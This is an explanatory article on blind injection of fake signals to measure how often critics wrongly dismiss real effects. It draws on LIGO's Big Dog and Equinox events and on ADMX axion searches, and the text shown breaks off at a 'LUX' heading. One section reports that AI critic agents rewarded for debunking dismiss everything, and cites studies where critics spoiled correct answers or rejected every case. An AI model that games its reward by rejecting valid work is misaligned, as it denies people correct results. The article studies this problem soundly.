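# Blind injection of synthetic signals to measure whether critics wrongly dismiss real effects

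## What a blind injection is and which error it measures

Blind injection is a method for testing the people or programs that judge claimed discoveries. An organiser secretly adds a synthetic signal to real data, then checks the judges' verdict against a record of what was added. The judges do not know whether, when or how often this will happen. The best-known example is from LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, whose physicists added imitation gravitational-wave signals to their own detectors. Dark-matter physicists, forensic laboratories and researchers who study peer review have run similar tests.

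The method measures how often critics wrongly dismiss real effects, a mistake that scientists ordinarily don't discover. If critics wrongly accept an anomaly, an observation that the accepted account does not explain, other groups try to build on it, their experiments fail, and the mistake tends to come out. If critics wrongly dismiss an anomaly, most people stop working on it, and nobody gathers the evidence that would have corrected the critics. Schweinfurth and Frommen (2024), in *Beyond the null*, make the related complaint that much has been written about false positive findings in animal behaviour research, and rather little about false negative ones.

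Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes it as having to evaluate a decision system on data the system itself produced. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the example of bail. A judge sees every defendant's criminal history but learns whether defendants reoffend only if they are released, so a judge who detains too many people gets almost no evidence of it. In science, a second group can happen to find a dismissed effect years later, but nobody can calculate an error rate from such chance discoveries.

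Medical screening gives an idea of how large the distortion can get. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* works through a hypothetical programme in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan looks abnormal for 100 patients, and biopsies of 75 of them find disease in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients in each group were typical of that group, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans had the disease, so the scan caught only 57% of cases. They may not have been typical, since doctors tend to biopsy the patients who worry them. If nobody with a normal scan had been biopsied, the scan would have appeared to catch every case, and dismissed anomalies usually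 go without follow-up in the same way.

### The four outcomes and the unresolved verdict

A claimed anomaly is either a genuine effect, produced by the claimed phenomenon, or an artifact, produced by noise, an instrument fault, contamination or a mistake in the analysis. A critic is any person, group or program that judges which of the two it is. A critic can err by accepting an artifact as genuine, which is a false acceptance, or by dismissing a genuine effect as an artifact, which is a false dismissal.

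Critics also often decline to decide. Unresolved verdicts need their own column, because a critic who asks for more data has not made the same mistake as one who blames a real effect on a loose cable. The table below gives invented figures for a critic who judges 100 anomalies.

| | Accepted | Dismissed | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effects | 11 | 6 (false dismissals) | 3 | 20 |
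| Artifacts | 4 (false acceptances) | 70 | 6 | 80 |

The false dismissal rate is the share of genuine effects that the critic dismisses, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. The critic also wrongly accepts 4 out of 80 artifacts, or 5%. It gets 90 of the 100 cases right, but a critic who dismissed everything unread would get 80. An observer with only the ordinary record sees 18 acceptances, learns in time that 4 were wrong, and concludes that the critic is, if anything, too lenient. The observer misses the 6 false dismissals because nobody reopens the 82 dismissed cases.

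A high false dismissal rate can be acceptable. Finn points out in *Issues in Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* that the right balance between false alarms and false dismissals depends on the consequences of each. A doctor testing for a serious illness will accept many false alarms to miss few patients. Finn wrote that gravitational-wave physicists might at first care so much about avoiding false alarms that they would risk dismissing many real signals. His rule for them was to set the highest false alarm rate they could tolerate, then choose the procedure within that limit that had the fewest false dismissals. The rule is sensible, but following it requires measuring both errors.

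### How a planted signal supplies the missing truth

The organisers create a planted signal, a synthetic signal that looks like a genuine effect, and add it to the data. They record what they did in a sealed register. The critic then analyses the data with the usual tools and arguments and commits to a verdict. The organisers open the register only after the verdict and compare the two. If the critic called a planted signal an "artifact", the organisers count a false dismissal.

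LIGO kept its register of injections in an envelope. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the analysts agreed in advance that a few colleagues could secretly inject some number of signals, possibly none. The members voted on their evidence before anyone opened the envelope, and so approved a discovery paper about the "Big Dog", a signal planted in September 2010.

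Critics must give their final verdict before the injections are revealed, since otherwise a critic can remember having been nearly convinced all along. It must also be possible that no signals were planted. A critic who knows there is exactly one fake can assume the first good candidate is the fake and relax, but if there may be none, every candidate might be real. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2010) describes an earlier LIGO exercise in which the organisers hid even whether they had injected anything.

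A critic who blames the instrument for a planted gravitational wave is literally correct, because the signal came from somebody moving a mirror. The test therefore depends on a convention that critics will judge the anomaly as though nobody were planting signals. LIGO's scientists followed this convention with the Big Dog. They searched for an instrumental cause, found no plausible one apart from a blind injection, and carried on as if the signal were real. The answer "this is probably one of your tests" is neither a dismissal nor an acceptance as the table defines them, so the organisers should record it separately.

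Planted signals measure only false dismissal. A critic who accepted everything would score perfectly on them, so organisers who also want to measure false acceptance have to plant known artifacts in the same way.

### Announced injections, software injections and blind analysis

LIGO's staff inject most of their synthetic signals openly. Biwer, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Validating gravitational-wave detections*, explain that in a hardware injection an actuator physically pushes one of the detector's mirrors, so the imitation signal passes through the whole instrument and its control system before it reaches the analysts. The staff use these injections to check that searches recover a known signal, that the calibration has the right sign, and that no auxiliary sensor responds when it should not. *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) reports thousands of them, made at scheduled and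 catalogued times, with a marker in the data files for every second that contains one. *Monitoring of Continuous-Wave Hardware Injections in LIGO Interferometers* (2026) describes their continued routine use in LIGO's fourth observing run. Announced injections are a good test of equipment and code but not of judgement, because everyone already knows the signal is synthetic.

A software injection adds simulated signals to the data during analysis, without touching the detector. Because this takes little effort, analysts can repeat it until they have precisely measured the fraction of signals of a given strength that an automated search recovers. Brown's *Testing the LIGO Inspiral Analysis with Hardware Injections* used hardware injections to confirm that software injections were adequate for this purpose. This fraction describes a search with a fixed threshold, before anyone argues about what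 the candidates are.

In one search, Abadie and colleagues used marked hardware injections to verify the chain from instrument to analysis software, software injections to measure sensitivity, and blind injections to test the "decision processes for evaluating any candidate events". An injection is blind if the people evaluating the data haven't been told about it, regardless of how it enters the data, so an organiser could also plant one in a spreadsheet.

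Blind analysis is close to the reverse of blind injection, despite the similar name. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) traces its use in particle physics to Luis Alvarez, who looked at an experiment by a group that claimed to have found free quarks (quarks outside any larger particle). He noticed that the group had applied several corrections to the raw data and had decided which runs to keep. He suggested that they analyse their data blind, and they published no further results on free quarks. Dark-matter searches commonly use a version that *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (Baxter, Bloch and colleagues, 2021) calls signal blinding, in which analysts mask the region where a signal would appear until they have settled every detail of the method.

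The same remedy that guards against finding too much, as in the Alvarez story, also guards against finding too little. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a bias among experimenters against claiming any disagreement with accepted theory. An experimenter whose result disagrees looks for a bug, probably finds one, fixes it, and repeats this until the agreement is acceptable. Each fix may be correct, but stopping the search at that point is a mistake, and a reader of the finished paper is unlikely to spot it. As evidence, the text cites published particle properties that shifted considerably over the years but never by more than one standard deviation at a time, and a set of electroweak measurements that matched the Standard Model better than their error bars should have allowed.

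Blind analysis hides a real result from the analyst so that they can't steer it. It doesn't provide an error rate, because the truth is still unknown after the result is revealed. Blind injection can provide one because it adds a signal that the organisers know is fake. It can also guard against bias, and Baxter and colleagues list salting, the dark-matter term for secretly adding fake events, among the protections.

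### Missing a signal and explaining it away

A planted signal can go unaccepted because nobody noticed it, or because somebody noticed it and then argued that it wasn't real. The literature does not always distinguish these two errors. *Estimating the sensitivity of wide-parameter-space searches for gravitational-wave pulsars* (2011) uses "false dismissal" for a real signal that noise has corrupted so badly that the analysis fails to identify it. Its false dismissal probability is the chance that the search's detection statistic falls below the threshold when a signal is present. This covers signals the search missed, not signals a critic considered and rejected.

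In *Spotlight searches for continuous gravitational waves triggered on radiometer candidates* (2026), an automated search looked for five known hardware injections and recovered four. The fifth imitated a neutron star whose rotation slows very quickly, at a rate well outside the range the search covered. The search missed it because of that limited range, not because of anyone's scepticism, and the obvious fix would be to widen the range.

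If a search misses a fraction $m$ of planted signals, and the critic dismisses a fraction $d$ of those that get through, then the total fraction lost is

$$L = m + (1-m)\,d.$$

If the search flags 40 of 50 planted signals and the critic dismisses 10 of those 40, then $m$ is 20%, $d$ is 25%, and $L$ is 40%. Someone who knew only $L$ could spend a year improving the detector when half of the losses came from the critic. Measuring $d$, the critic's false dismissal rate, requires a record of which planted signals reached the critic.

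Vetoes, the rules that discard data or candidates because of a known disturbance, can cause either misses or false dismissals. In the search by Abadie and colleagues, some data-quality flags determined which stretches of data the algorithms would process. A signal in an excluded stretch is a miss. Other rules discarded a candidate after the algorithms had found it, because environmental or instrumental sensors had registered a disturbance around the time of the candidate. A genuine signal discarded this way is a false dismissal in which the critic is a rule.

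### Why a debunker agent might dismiss too much

A debunker agent is an AI critic whose instructions or rewards direct it to explain claimed anomalies as artifacts. Fa and Culjak (2026) give a good reason to want one in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They argue that AI agents now produce plausible analyses faster than anyone can verify them, so the same agents should spend their effort looking for ways a claim can fail.

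Their own demonstration also shows how this could go wrong. They gave two agents the same American health survey. Agent A was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer depressive symptoms, and agent B was told to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. Agent A reported that the depression score falls by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and agent B reported essentially no change (p = 0.855). The results conflict less than they seem to, because on agent A's scale, agent B's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes agent A's estimate. Agent B had found a defensible specification that was too imprecise to detect an association of that size, which does not show that the association was absent. Nobody knows the true association in that survey, so the experiment cannot settle which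 agent was wrong. It could have done so if an association of known size had been planted in the data.

Incentives push in the same direction. An agent that is rewarded for every artifact it explains, and not penalised for dismissing a real effect, does best by dismissing everything, even an anomaly it considers 95% likely to be real. The ordinary record would do little to correct this, because few dismissals in it turn out to be wrong. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder form in an AI critic trained on mathematics problems, where a reward that mainly favoured correcting wrong answers made the critic more aggressive and more likely to spoil right ones. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by AI models, found the extreme form as well, with most false rejections coming from programs that rejected every case, good or bad.

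## LIGO's blind injections and the verdicts they received

LIGO's physicists made blind injections during two observing runs, one that ended in October 2007 and one in 2009–2010. Each LIGO detector sends a laser beam down two perpendicular arms, 4 kilometres long in the main instruments, and reflects it from a mirror at the end of each. A gravitational wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by much less than the width of a proton. To imitate a wave, the organisers calculated the movement it would cause and sent that pattern to the system that controls the mirrors' positions, which used a coil to push one mirror back and forth. They did this at each site, with the timing and strength that a wave from a chosen point in the sky would have had there. *GW070605* (Fong, Cannon and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIGO's staff made ordinary injections through the end mirror of the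 X arm and blind ones through the end mirror of the Y arm.

Only a small team knew what it had planted. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, says the team members were sworn to silence until the envelope was opened. They also left out the marker that accompanies ordinary injections in the data.

### How the physicists judged a candidate

The detectors produce glitches, short bursts of noise that can resemble a signal. The main defence is to require that a signal appear at more than one site. LIGO has detectors at Hanford in Washington State and at Livingston in Louisiana, about 3,000 kilometres apart, and it shares data with Virgo, a similar detector near Pisa. Glitches at two sites still coincide now and then by accident. If they occur at rates $R_1$ and $R_2$ and last $\delta t_1$ and $\delta t_2$, accidental coincidences occur at a rate of roughly

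$$R \approx R_1 R_2\,(\delta t_1 + \delta t_2).$$

With one glitch an hour at each site, each lasting 10 milliseconds, this comes to about one coincidence every 20 years.

The formula is too simple for real searches, which also compare the strength and shape of the two events, so the physicists count accidental coincidences instead. They shift one detector's data by several seconds relative to the other's and run the search again. A real wave crosses from one site to the other in about a hundredth of a second, so anything that coincides in the shifted data is an accident. They repeat this with hundreds or thousands of shifts and can get centuries of this time-shifted background from a few months of data. A candidate's false alarm rate is the number of background events at least as strong as the candidate, divided by the total length of the shifted data. If 500 years of shifted data contain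 ten such events, the rate is once per 50 years.

*Gravitational Waves* names two assumptions behind the method. The first is that nothing disturbs both sites at the same moment. A lightning strike in Kansas might, but physicists have measured the effect of distant lightning and found it negligible. The second assumption, which caused trouble in 2010, is that real waves are too rare to add much to the background.

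The team searching for inspirals, the signals of two dense stars or black holes spiralling together, graded its vetoes by how well it understood the problem behind each. Some covered severe faults, or disturbances with a known route into the detector's output. Others relied only on the observation that glitches were more common when a certain sensor registered a disturbance. Such a statistical correlation is a good reason to distrust a stretch of data, but it is weak evidence about any particular event within it.

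Human reviewers then took the surviving candidates through a checklist, which Gouaty (2008) describes in *Detection Confidence Tests for Burst and Inspiral Candidate Events*. They checked whether the data file was intact, whether the detector was behaving normally, and whether any environmental sensor had registered a disturbance. They also checked whether the event looked like a known type of signal, whether independent algorithms found it too, and whether telescopes saw anything at the same time.

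In one of Gouaty's two examples, the candidate was a simulated wave made by moving a mirror. At the same moment, a seismometer near one of the Hanford mirrors registered a tremor stronger than 99.7% of those at randomly chosen times. Under the checklist, a reviewer cannot reject the candidate for that reason alone and must check whether the tremor reached the detector's output. The output was no more disturbed than at random times and had no pattern matching the tremor, so Gouaty concluded that the tremor was probably not the cause. He knew the answer in advance, so the example illustrates the rule but does not test whether reviewers would follow it.

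The other example was a false alarm. At the time, the Livingston detector could detect a standard pair of neutron stars only out to about 2.5 megaparsecs, compared with 8.5 to 10.5 for most of that day. Gouaty treated this as a reason for suspicion, but ruled the candidate out only after a test of how well the data fitted the expected waveform gave bad results for the whole two seconds around the event.

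For the strongest candidate of the 2009–2010 run, an independent Detection Committee also rechecked the work, and then all members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations voted.

### The Equinox event

In September 2007 a search for short bursts of gravitational waves picked out a candidate that physicists later called the Equinox event. Burst searches make no assumption about the shape of the wave. Abadie and colleagues report that it was the only candidate to pass thresholds the analysts had set beforehand using time-shifted data and simulations. All five detectors in the network were running at the time, and the checklist turned up no instrument fault or environmental disturbance.

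However, only one of the three search algorithms had found the event. The event resembled ordinary background in the second algorithm's results, and it failed a final test of how well two detectors at Hanford agreed. The third algorithm searched only above 300 hertz, so its failure to find an event at 110 hertz was not evidence for or against it. The low frequency was also a reason for doubt, because all the detectors were unsteady in that range.

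The analysts accumulated about 500 years of background and estimated that noise would produce such an event once per 43 years. They then had to allow for the number of places in which they had looked. They had 266 days of data, but they had searched it with several algorithms, in several frequency bands and with different combinations of detectors, and a strong event in any of these searches would have caught their attention. Added together, the searches covered the equivalent of 5.1 years. The chance that noise alone would produce at least one event this rare was therefore

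$$P = 1 - e^{-5.1/43} \approx 0.11.$$

Abadie and colleagues put the false-alarm probability, adjusted for the number of searches, on the order of 10%. The adjustment is correct and made a large difference. If the analysts had counted the 266 days only once, the same formula would have given 1.7%. How many searches to count is partly a matter of judgement, and a critic who wants to weaken a candidate can usually think of a few more to include.

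The sociologist Harry Collins followed the discussions from inside the collaboration and recounts them in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011). The physicists argued for about eighteen months before the organisers opened the envelope. Collins traces much of their caution to the field's history. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber had announced detections that other groups could not reproduce, and nobody wanted to repeat the episode. Finn described much the same preference for avoiding false alarms, even if that meant missing real signals.

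The physicists considered a 10% chance of an accident too high to exclude one, so they left the event "neither confirmed nor ruled out". The envelope showed that it was a planted signal, the only burst in that round of blind injections. The algorithm that found it had also recovered its waveform accurately.

The collaboration left the verdict unresolved, which was defensible and was not a false dismissal. A physicist who expected a real burst this strong in fewer than one in ten such searches had good reason to consider noise more likely. Because the organisers had planted a signal near the limit of what the evidence could support, the result shows more about how much evidence the collaboration wanted than about any habit of explaining signals away.

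### The inspiral signal and the earthquake

The organisers injected a second signal in the same run, imitating two objects of 5.1 and 1.1 solar masses spiralling together. They happened to inject it while earthquakes near Sumatra were shaking the ground at Livingston. The shaking lasted 30 to 40 minutes, and one of the statistical vetoes, which covered periods of strong low-frequency shaking, removed the Livingston data from that period.

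The search also picked up the signal in the two detectors LIGO then had at Hanford. But these stood in the same place and shared much of their noise, so the analysts could not reliably estimate a background for the pair. The veto had removed a strong coincidence between distant sites, which left the event without a usable false alarm rate.

The search team had prepared for this sort of mistake. After making its main list of candidates, it planned to look again at the times that the statistical vetoes had removed, in case they contained anything exceptional. But the organisers revealed the injections after the team had finished the main list and before it had taken the second look. By the time anyone examined the vetoed candidate, everyone knew it was an injection, so the team never made a blind decision about whether to overrule the veto.

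The team investigated anyway. The veto had a sound basis, because the shaking did produce false coincidences. In the time-shifted data, these became more common a few minutes after the candidate, when the ground motion peaked. But each involved only Livingston and one Hanford detector, and they were weaker than the candidate, which had appeared in all three LIGO detectors. No accidental coincidence of all three occurred during the shaking. The Livingston output during the candidate also looked nothing like its output during the false coincidences.

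The collaborations concluded that the seismic warning did not substantially weaken the candidate. They wrote that, without the injection, they would probably have pursued it, "dismissing seismic activity as its cause". This is the reasoning that Gouaty's checklist calls for, and it is probably right about the earthquake. But it is weak evidence of what the physicists would have done, because they wrote it after learning the answer, and blind injection exists to remove that advantage. The available background also contained nothing as strong as the candidate, so they could say only that noise would produce such an event less than once in 14 years. The Equinox event had an estimated rate of once in 43 years and still did not convince them. More time shifts might have lowered the limit for the inspiral considerably, but nobody can know whether that would have convinced them.

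### The Big Dog

On 16 September 2010 the detectors at Hanford and Livingston recorded a chirp, a signal that rises in frequency as two dense objects spiral together. A fast burst search flagged it within minutes. The physicists alerted partner telescopes, which found no matching flash of light or X-rays. One likely source region lay in the constellation Canis Major, so the event became known as Big Dog.

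*Gravitational Waves* reports that nearly everyone soon believed the event was either real or a blind injection, but that some worries remained because Virgo had detected very little, a loud glitch had occurred at Livingston nine seconds earlier, and the signal fitted an older, cruder waveform model better than the most advanced one.

The analysts could answer the first two. Virgo was about four times less sensitive than the LIGO detectors, so they should have expected a faint signal there. The glitch belonged to a known family that appeared 10 to 30 times a day at Livingston. The chirp had passed through the detector's sensitive range in under four seconds, so the two did not overlap. The signal was still there when the analysts removed the glitch and reran the search.

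Late in the run, the search team began to discard data within eight seconds of any extremely loud glitch. A similar veto with a window two seconds wider could have taken the Big Dog off the main list too, although the team still checked the discarded times for strong events.

#### A signal in its own background

To estimate the false alarm rate, the analysts first used their usual 100 time shifts, but from these they could conclude only that noise would produce such an event less than once in 23 years. They then tried every possible shift, in steps of five seconds, on four months of data. This gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of background, in which they found five accidental coincidences at least as strong as the candidate.

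All five included the Big Dog's Hanford signal. When the analysts shifted the data, that signal no longer lined up with the matching signal at Livingston, but it could still line up with an ordinary Livingston glitch. It was so strong that even a modest glitch gave a high combined score, so the candidate contaminated the background used to assess it.

Removing the candidate from the data before estimating the background is correct if the candidate is a real signal, because the background should contain only noise. But if the candidate is a huge glitch at Hanford that happened to coincide with a small one at Livingston, removing it deletes the best evidence that Hanford produces glitches of that size and makes the candidate look rarer than it was. Whether to remove the candidate therefore depends on whether it is real, which the estimate is supposed to help determine.

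The collaborations chose the cautious option and left the candidate in the background estimate. That estimate contained five events as strong as the candidate in 200,000 years, or one every 40,000 years. The analysts had searched three mass ranges and two detector combinations, so they divided 40,000 by six and reported a false alarm rate of about once in 7,000 years. With the candidate removed, no background event was as strong. *Gravitational Waves* reports that an extrapolation suggests a rate about 100 times lower, but stresses that the extrapolation does not establish that rate.

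The choice hardly mattered for the Big Dog, because a false-alarm rate of once in 7,000 years was convincing enough. But it makes real signals look less significant than they are, which might decide the verdict in a closer case. Fong and colleagues have since run a modern search program on the same data and obtained a false-alarm rate of $2.7 \times 10^{-23}$ per year. Their program calculates the rate from a statistical model of the noise instead of counting shifted coincidences, so a rate that small is only as reliable as the model.

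#### The search that ranked it as noise

The burst search picked up the Big Dog first, but *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the second joint LIGO-Virgo run* (2012) confirms that the event fell below the threshold in that search's final analysis. Noise would produce an equally strong event once every 1.1 years, while the threshold was once every 8 years for each frequency band. In about 207 days of data, the chance of at least one noise event that strong was roughly 40%.

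The slides *Blind Injection Studies in LVC* (端山 [Hayama], 2011) give the burst figure as once in 3.27 years, also below the threshold. This differs from the published paper's figure by a factor of three. The search covered three frequency bands, so the slides probably give the rate for one band and the paper the rate for all three.

The same event therefore counted as a once-in-7,000-years discovery in the inspiral search but an unremarkable fluctuation in the burst search. The inspiral search compared the data with calculated chirps, which few glitches resemble. The burst search accepted signals of any shape, so it had to distinguish the Big Dog from glitches of any shape. A second burst algorithm missed the event because it had selected the glitch nine seconds earlier instead. 端山 reports that the chirp was plain to see once the analysts pointed the algorithm to the event.

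A reviewer who had only the burst results would have had little reason to take the event seriously. The choice of test would have caused that dismissal, and being more open-minded would not have corrected it.

#### The vote and the envelope

The members voted unanimously to announce the discovery if the envelope was empty. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, the organisers opened it on 14 March 2011 at a meeting in Arcadia, California, in front of 300 people and another 100 on a video link, and revealed that the Big Dog was a blind injection.

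Some details did not match. The analysts thought they had found two black holes in or near Canis Major, while the organisers had simulated a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. Within hours, the discrepancy was traced to two errors in the injection software. It used an outdated waveform model and had the wrong sign for one detector, which moved the apparent source to a different part of the sky. Once the analysis accounted for these errors, it recovered the right values.

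The outdated model also explained the last worry, which was that the signal fit the cruder waveform better. The analysts had noticed real evidence that the signal was synthetic but had treated it as a minor puzzle. This was reasonable, since real signals often fit the best available theory imperfectly, and a critic who rejected every candidate with an unexplained detail would reject nearly all of them.

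The Big Dog is the only planted signal that LIGO took through its whole process, from detection to vote, and accepted. It was strong and had a shape the physicists had spent years preparing to find. Their verdict is good evidence that they would not explain away a textbook inspiral, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a faint or unfamiliar signal.

### GW070605, the injection nobody recorded

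In 2026 Fong and colleagues reported that they had unexpectedly found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007. They were rerunning the old LIGO data through a modern search program to measure how much search methods had improved. The program estimated the false alarm rate at $8.6 \times 10^{-10}$ per year, or about once in 1.2 billion years.

Only the Livingston detector had been running at the time. The 2007 searches needed a coincidence between detectors and could not estimate the background for a single detector, so they never examined that stretch of data. The public list of injections had no entry for it either.

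A plot of the data showed a sharp glitch almost exactly at the moment of the supposed merger, and no visible chirp. The authors distrusted the coincidence and looked further. In the records of the commands sent to the mirrors, they found a chirp in the Y-arm channel that matched the event. They concluded that it was an undocumented blind injection into a single detector. Calling it blind is an inference from the channel, since the organisers used the Y arm for blind injections. The authors had suspected that the injection team accidentally cut the waveform off too early, which would have jolted the mirror and caused the glitch.

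The data contained an artificial merger signal, and the program had assessed it correctly, but most reviewers who saw that plot would probably have blamed the glitch. Fong and colleagues call the glitch and the missing chirp "uninformative" and argue that a veto on those grounds would have been unwise.

Their argument against vetoing by eye is strong, but the case is unusual. If they are right about the cause, the glitch was part of the injection, whereas a natural merger would coincide with a glitch only by chance. The glitch was also useful because it made them suspicious enough to check the mirror commands, which showed that the event had not come from space. They treated the coincidence as a reason to investigate rather than as a verdict, which is how Gouaty's checklist treats a tremor.

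The same search produced two more strong candidates, from November 2005 and May 2006, with estimated false alarm rates of about once in 45,000 years and once in 15,000 years. Each appeared in one detector, with a glitch nearby and no visible chirp. The mirror channels show no injection at either time. The paper draws no conclusion about them. A critic who called them artifacts might well be right, but no register exists to check that verdict against.

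### The tally

LIGO's organisers planted at least one more signal. The slides by 端山 describe an imitation pulsar, a steady wave lasting about 20 days, in the 2009–2010 run. The organisers revealed it before the analysts had finished analysing the last part of that run's data. The standard searches expected much longer signals and could not have detected it without a change of settings. A narrower follow-up search found it once the analysts knew about it.

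| Planted signal | What the searches did | Human verdict before the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| GW070605, June 2007 | Did not examine the data, with one detector running | None (untested) |
| Inspiral, 2007 | Found it, then vetoed it for seismic activity | None (vetoed) |
| Equinox event, September 2007 | One of three algorithms found it | Unresolved |
| Big Dog, September 2010 | Inspiral search found it; burst search ranked it below threshold | Accepted |
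| Imitation pulsar, 2009–2010 | Had not finished when the organisers revealed it | None (untested) |

People gave a blind verdict on two of the five injections, accepting one and leaving the other unresolved. It would be wrong to report this as a false dismissal rate of zero, if only because a group that dismissed half of all real signals would still have a one in four chance of dismissing neither.

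More cases of the same kind would not have fixed this. The Big Dog was strong and the Equinox event was marginal. Any group of critics will accept more strong signals than marginal ones, so the rate would depend mainly on how strong the organisers chose to make their signals. The critics had also changed by 2010, because the collaboration had been through the Equinox argument and its members knew that any good candidate might be an injection.

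The result also depends on whether the vetoes count as part of the critic. If they do, the critic dismissed one of three signals, the inspiral; if the critic is the physicists alone, that signal never reached them. The number of planted signals is uncertain too, because GW070605 was missing from the records for almost nineteen years and was found only because a later program could search data from a single detector.

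## Making a planted signal that passes for a real one

The software that injected the Big Dog had errors, and a stricter critic than LIGO's analysts could have correctly rejected the signal because of them. A planted signal must therefore match a genuine effect under every test the critic can run.

Physicists searching for dark matter, the unidentified substance that makes up most of the matter in the universe, have planted signals for years. Nobody has confirmed a detection of a dark-matter particle, so they build their fakes from theory and calibration sources rather than copying a real signal.

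### How ADMX plants a synthetic axion

The Axion Dark Matter Experiment (ADMX) looks for axions, which are hypothetical, extremely light particles. In a strong magnetic field, an axion should occasionally turn into a microwave photon whose frequency depends on the axion's mass. Nobody knows the mass, so the physicists slowly tune a resonant metal cavity across a range of frequencies. At the right frequency, a narrow peak of roughly $10^{-23}$ watts should appear above the noise.

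*Axion Dark Matter eXperiment* (Bartram, Braine and colleagues, 2020) describes how the injection team imitates an axion signal. A waveform generator produces a signal about 500 hertz wide, with the spread of frequencies expected from axions moving through the galaxy. The team shifts the signal up to a chosen microwave frequency and feeds it into the cavity through a weakly coupled antenna at the base. The signal then passes through the same amplifiers and analysis as a real one would. The team calibrated its strength beforehand by injecting signals of known power and measuring the output.

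The physicists also added 1,773 simulated signals to the data in software, and the analysis flagged 1,684 of them, so the search itself missed about 5%.

ADMX scans about 10 megahertz at a time and typically finds around ten candidates in each stretch. The candidates then go through a series of checks, whose order has varied slightly between runs.

| Check | A real axion | A planted signal |
|---|---|---|
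| Scan the frequency again | Persists | Persists |
| Switch off the injections | Persists | Disappears, unless the team leaves it on |
| Tune the cavity towards and away from it | Strongest on resonance | Strongest on resonance |
| Look for it with an antenna outside the experiment | Absent | Absent |
| Use a second cavity mode | Disappears | Remains |
| Lower the magnetic field | Weakens with the square of the field | Should not weaken in this way |

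A planted signal of this kind can't imitate an axion in the last two checks. A cavity can resonate in several patterns, called modes. In the mode that ADMX uses for its search, the electric field points the same way throughout the cavity, so the contributions of axions at the top and bottom add up. In the second mode, the field points in opposite directions in the two halves, so the contributions cancel and an axion signal should disappear. A signal from an antenna at one end of the cavity need not disappear. The magnet ramp, in which the physicists lower the magnetic field, also exposes a fake, because the waveform generator's signal doesn't depend on the magnet.

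### Three runs, and what the rejections meant

*Extended Search for the Invisible Axion with the Axion Dark Matter Experiment* (Braine, Cervantes and colleagues, 2019) reports three signals that persisted through the repeated scans. Two were not strongest on resonance, so the physicists attributed them to radio interference. The third, at 730.195 megahertz, was strongest on resonance and had the power and width expected of an axion. The physicists decided to ramp the magnet, but the procedure required the injection team to disclose any remaining injections first, and the team revealed that the signal was synthetic.

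The planted signal had passed every check it faced, but the physicists never reached a final verdict. Their decision to ramp the magnet shows that they took the candidate seriously, but not that they accepted it. If they had ramped the magnet, they would presumably have correctly rejected the signal.

*Search for "Invisible" Axion Dark Matter* (Bartram, Braine and colleagues, 2021) describes a candidate signal at 896.448 megahertz that persisted, stayed at the same frequency and did not show up on an outside antenna. Unlike every other persistent candidate in that search, it was strongest on resonance, and its shape matched the prediction within the statistical uncertainty. Because the signal was still there when the physicists switched to the second mode, they concluded that it was not an axion and skipped the magnet ramp. They learned afterwards that it had been planted.

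Carosi, Cisneros and colleagues (2025), in *Search for Axion Dark Matter from 1.1 to 1.3 GHz with ADMX*, list ten persistent candidates, nine of them synthetic. Eight of the nine disappeared when the team switched off the injections, and the ninth failed the second-mode test. The team describes the eight as blind in the text, but states in a table note that a blinded injection would have stayed on at that stage. Either way, eliminating them by switching off the injections required no judgement about whether they looked like axions.

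The ADMX physicists were right to dismiss all nine planted signals in that run, because the signals failed the second-mode test, which a true axion would have passed. Counting only the verdicts would still give a false dismissal rate of 100%.

### When to exclude a planted signal

Rejecting a planted signal does not count as a false dismissal if the critic relied on a test that the signal failed and a genuine effect would have passed. The organisers should apply this rule strictly, because any critic can claim afterwards to have noticed something artificial. The critic must have named the test and its result before the organisers opened the register. Someone else should also confirm that a genuine effect would have passed. An objection such as "it remained in the second mode" is specific enough to qualify, but "it looked too clean" is not.

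Excluding flawed signals only when a critic rejects them would favour critics who test less thoroughly. Suppose the organisers plant 20 signals, and 8 of them have a flaw that one laborious test would expose. Two critics each wrongly dismiss 3 of the 12 sound signals. The first also runs the laborious test and rejects the 8 flawed signals, so the organisers exclude those and calculate a rate of 3 out of 12, or 25%. The second never runs the test and accepts all 8, so the organisers calculate 3 out of 20, or 15%. The second critic gets a better score, although both did equally well on the sound signals. To avoid this, the organisers should drop all 8 flawed signals for both critics, whatever the verdicts were, and report how many they dropped.

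ADMX could not do this, because every signal that enters through the antenna has the same flaw and none would be left. Organisers with this problem can ask for a verdict before the first check their planted signals cannot pass. By that standard, the signal in the 2019 paper, the one in the 2021 paper and the ninth in the 2025 paper all survived. But the earlier checks are mostly mechanical, so these three successes are better evidence of how well ADMX's procedure works than of how well its physicists judge signals.

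### Salting

Other experiments look for weakly interacting massive particles, or WIMPs, a much heavier candidate for dark matter. A WIMP should occasionally hit an atomic nucleus in a detector deep underground. Nearly everything the detector records is radioactivity or noise, and the analysts write rules, called cuts, to discard it. If they can see the few events that look like WIMPs while they write the cuts, they may choose a cut because it removes an event they don't want or keeps one they do. They can do this without being dishonest, because most events have some odd feature that could justify a cut.

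Signal blinding would prevent this, but then the physicists could not study the noise in the hidden region. Salting lets them see all the data. An analyst who finds a WIMP-like event doesn't know whether it is real, so they have little reason to tailor a cut to it.

#### LUX

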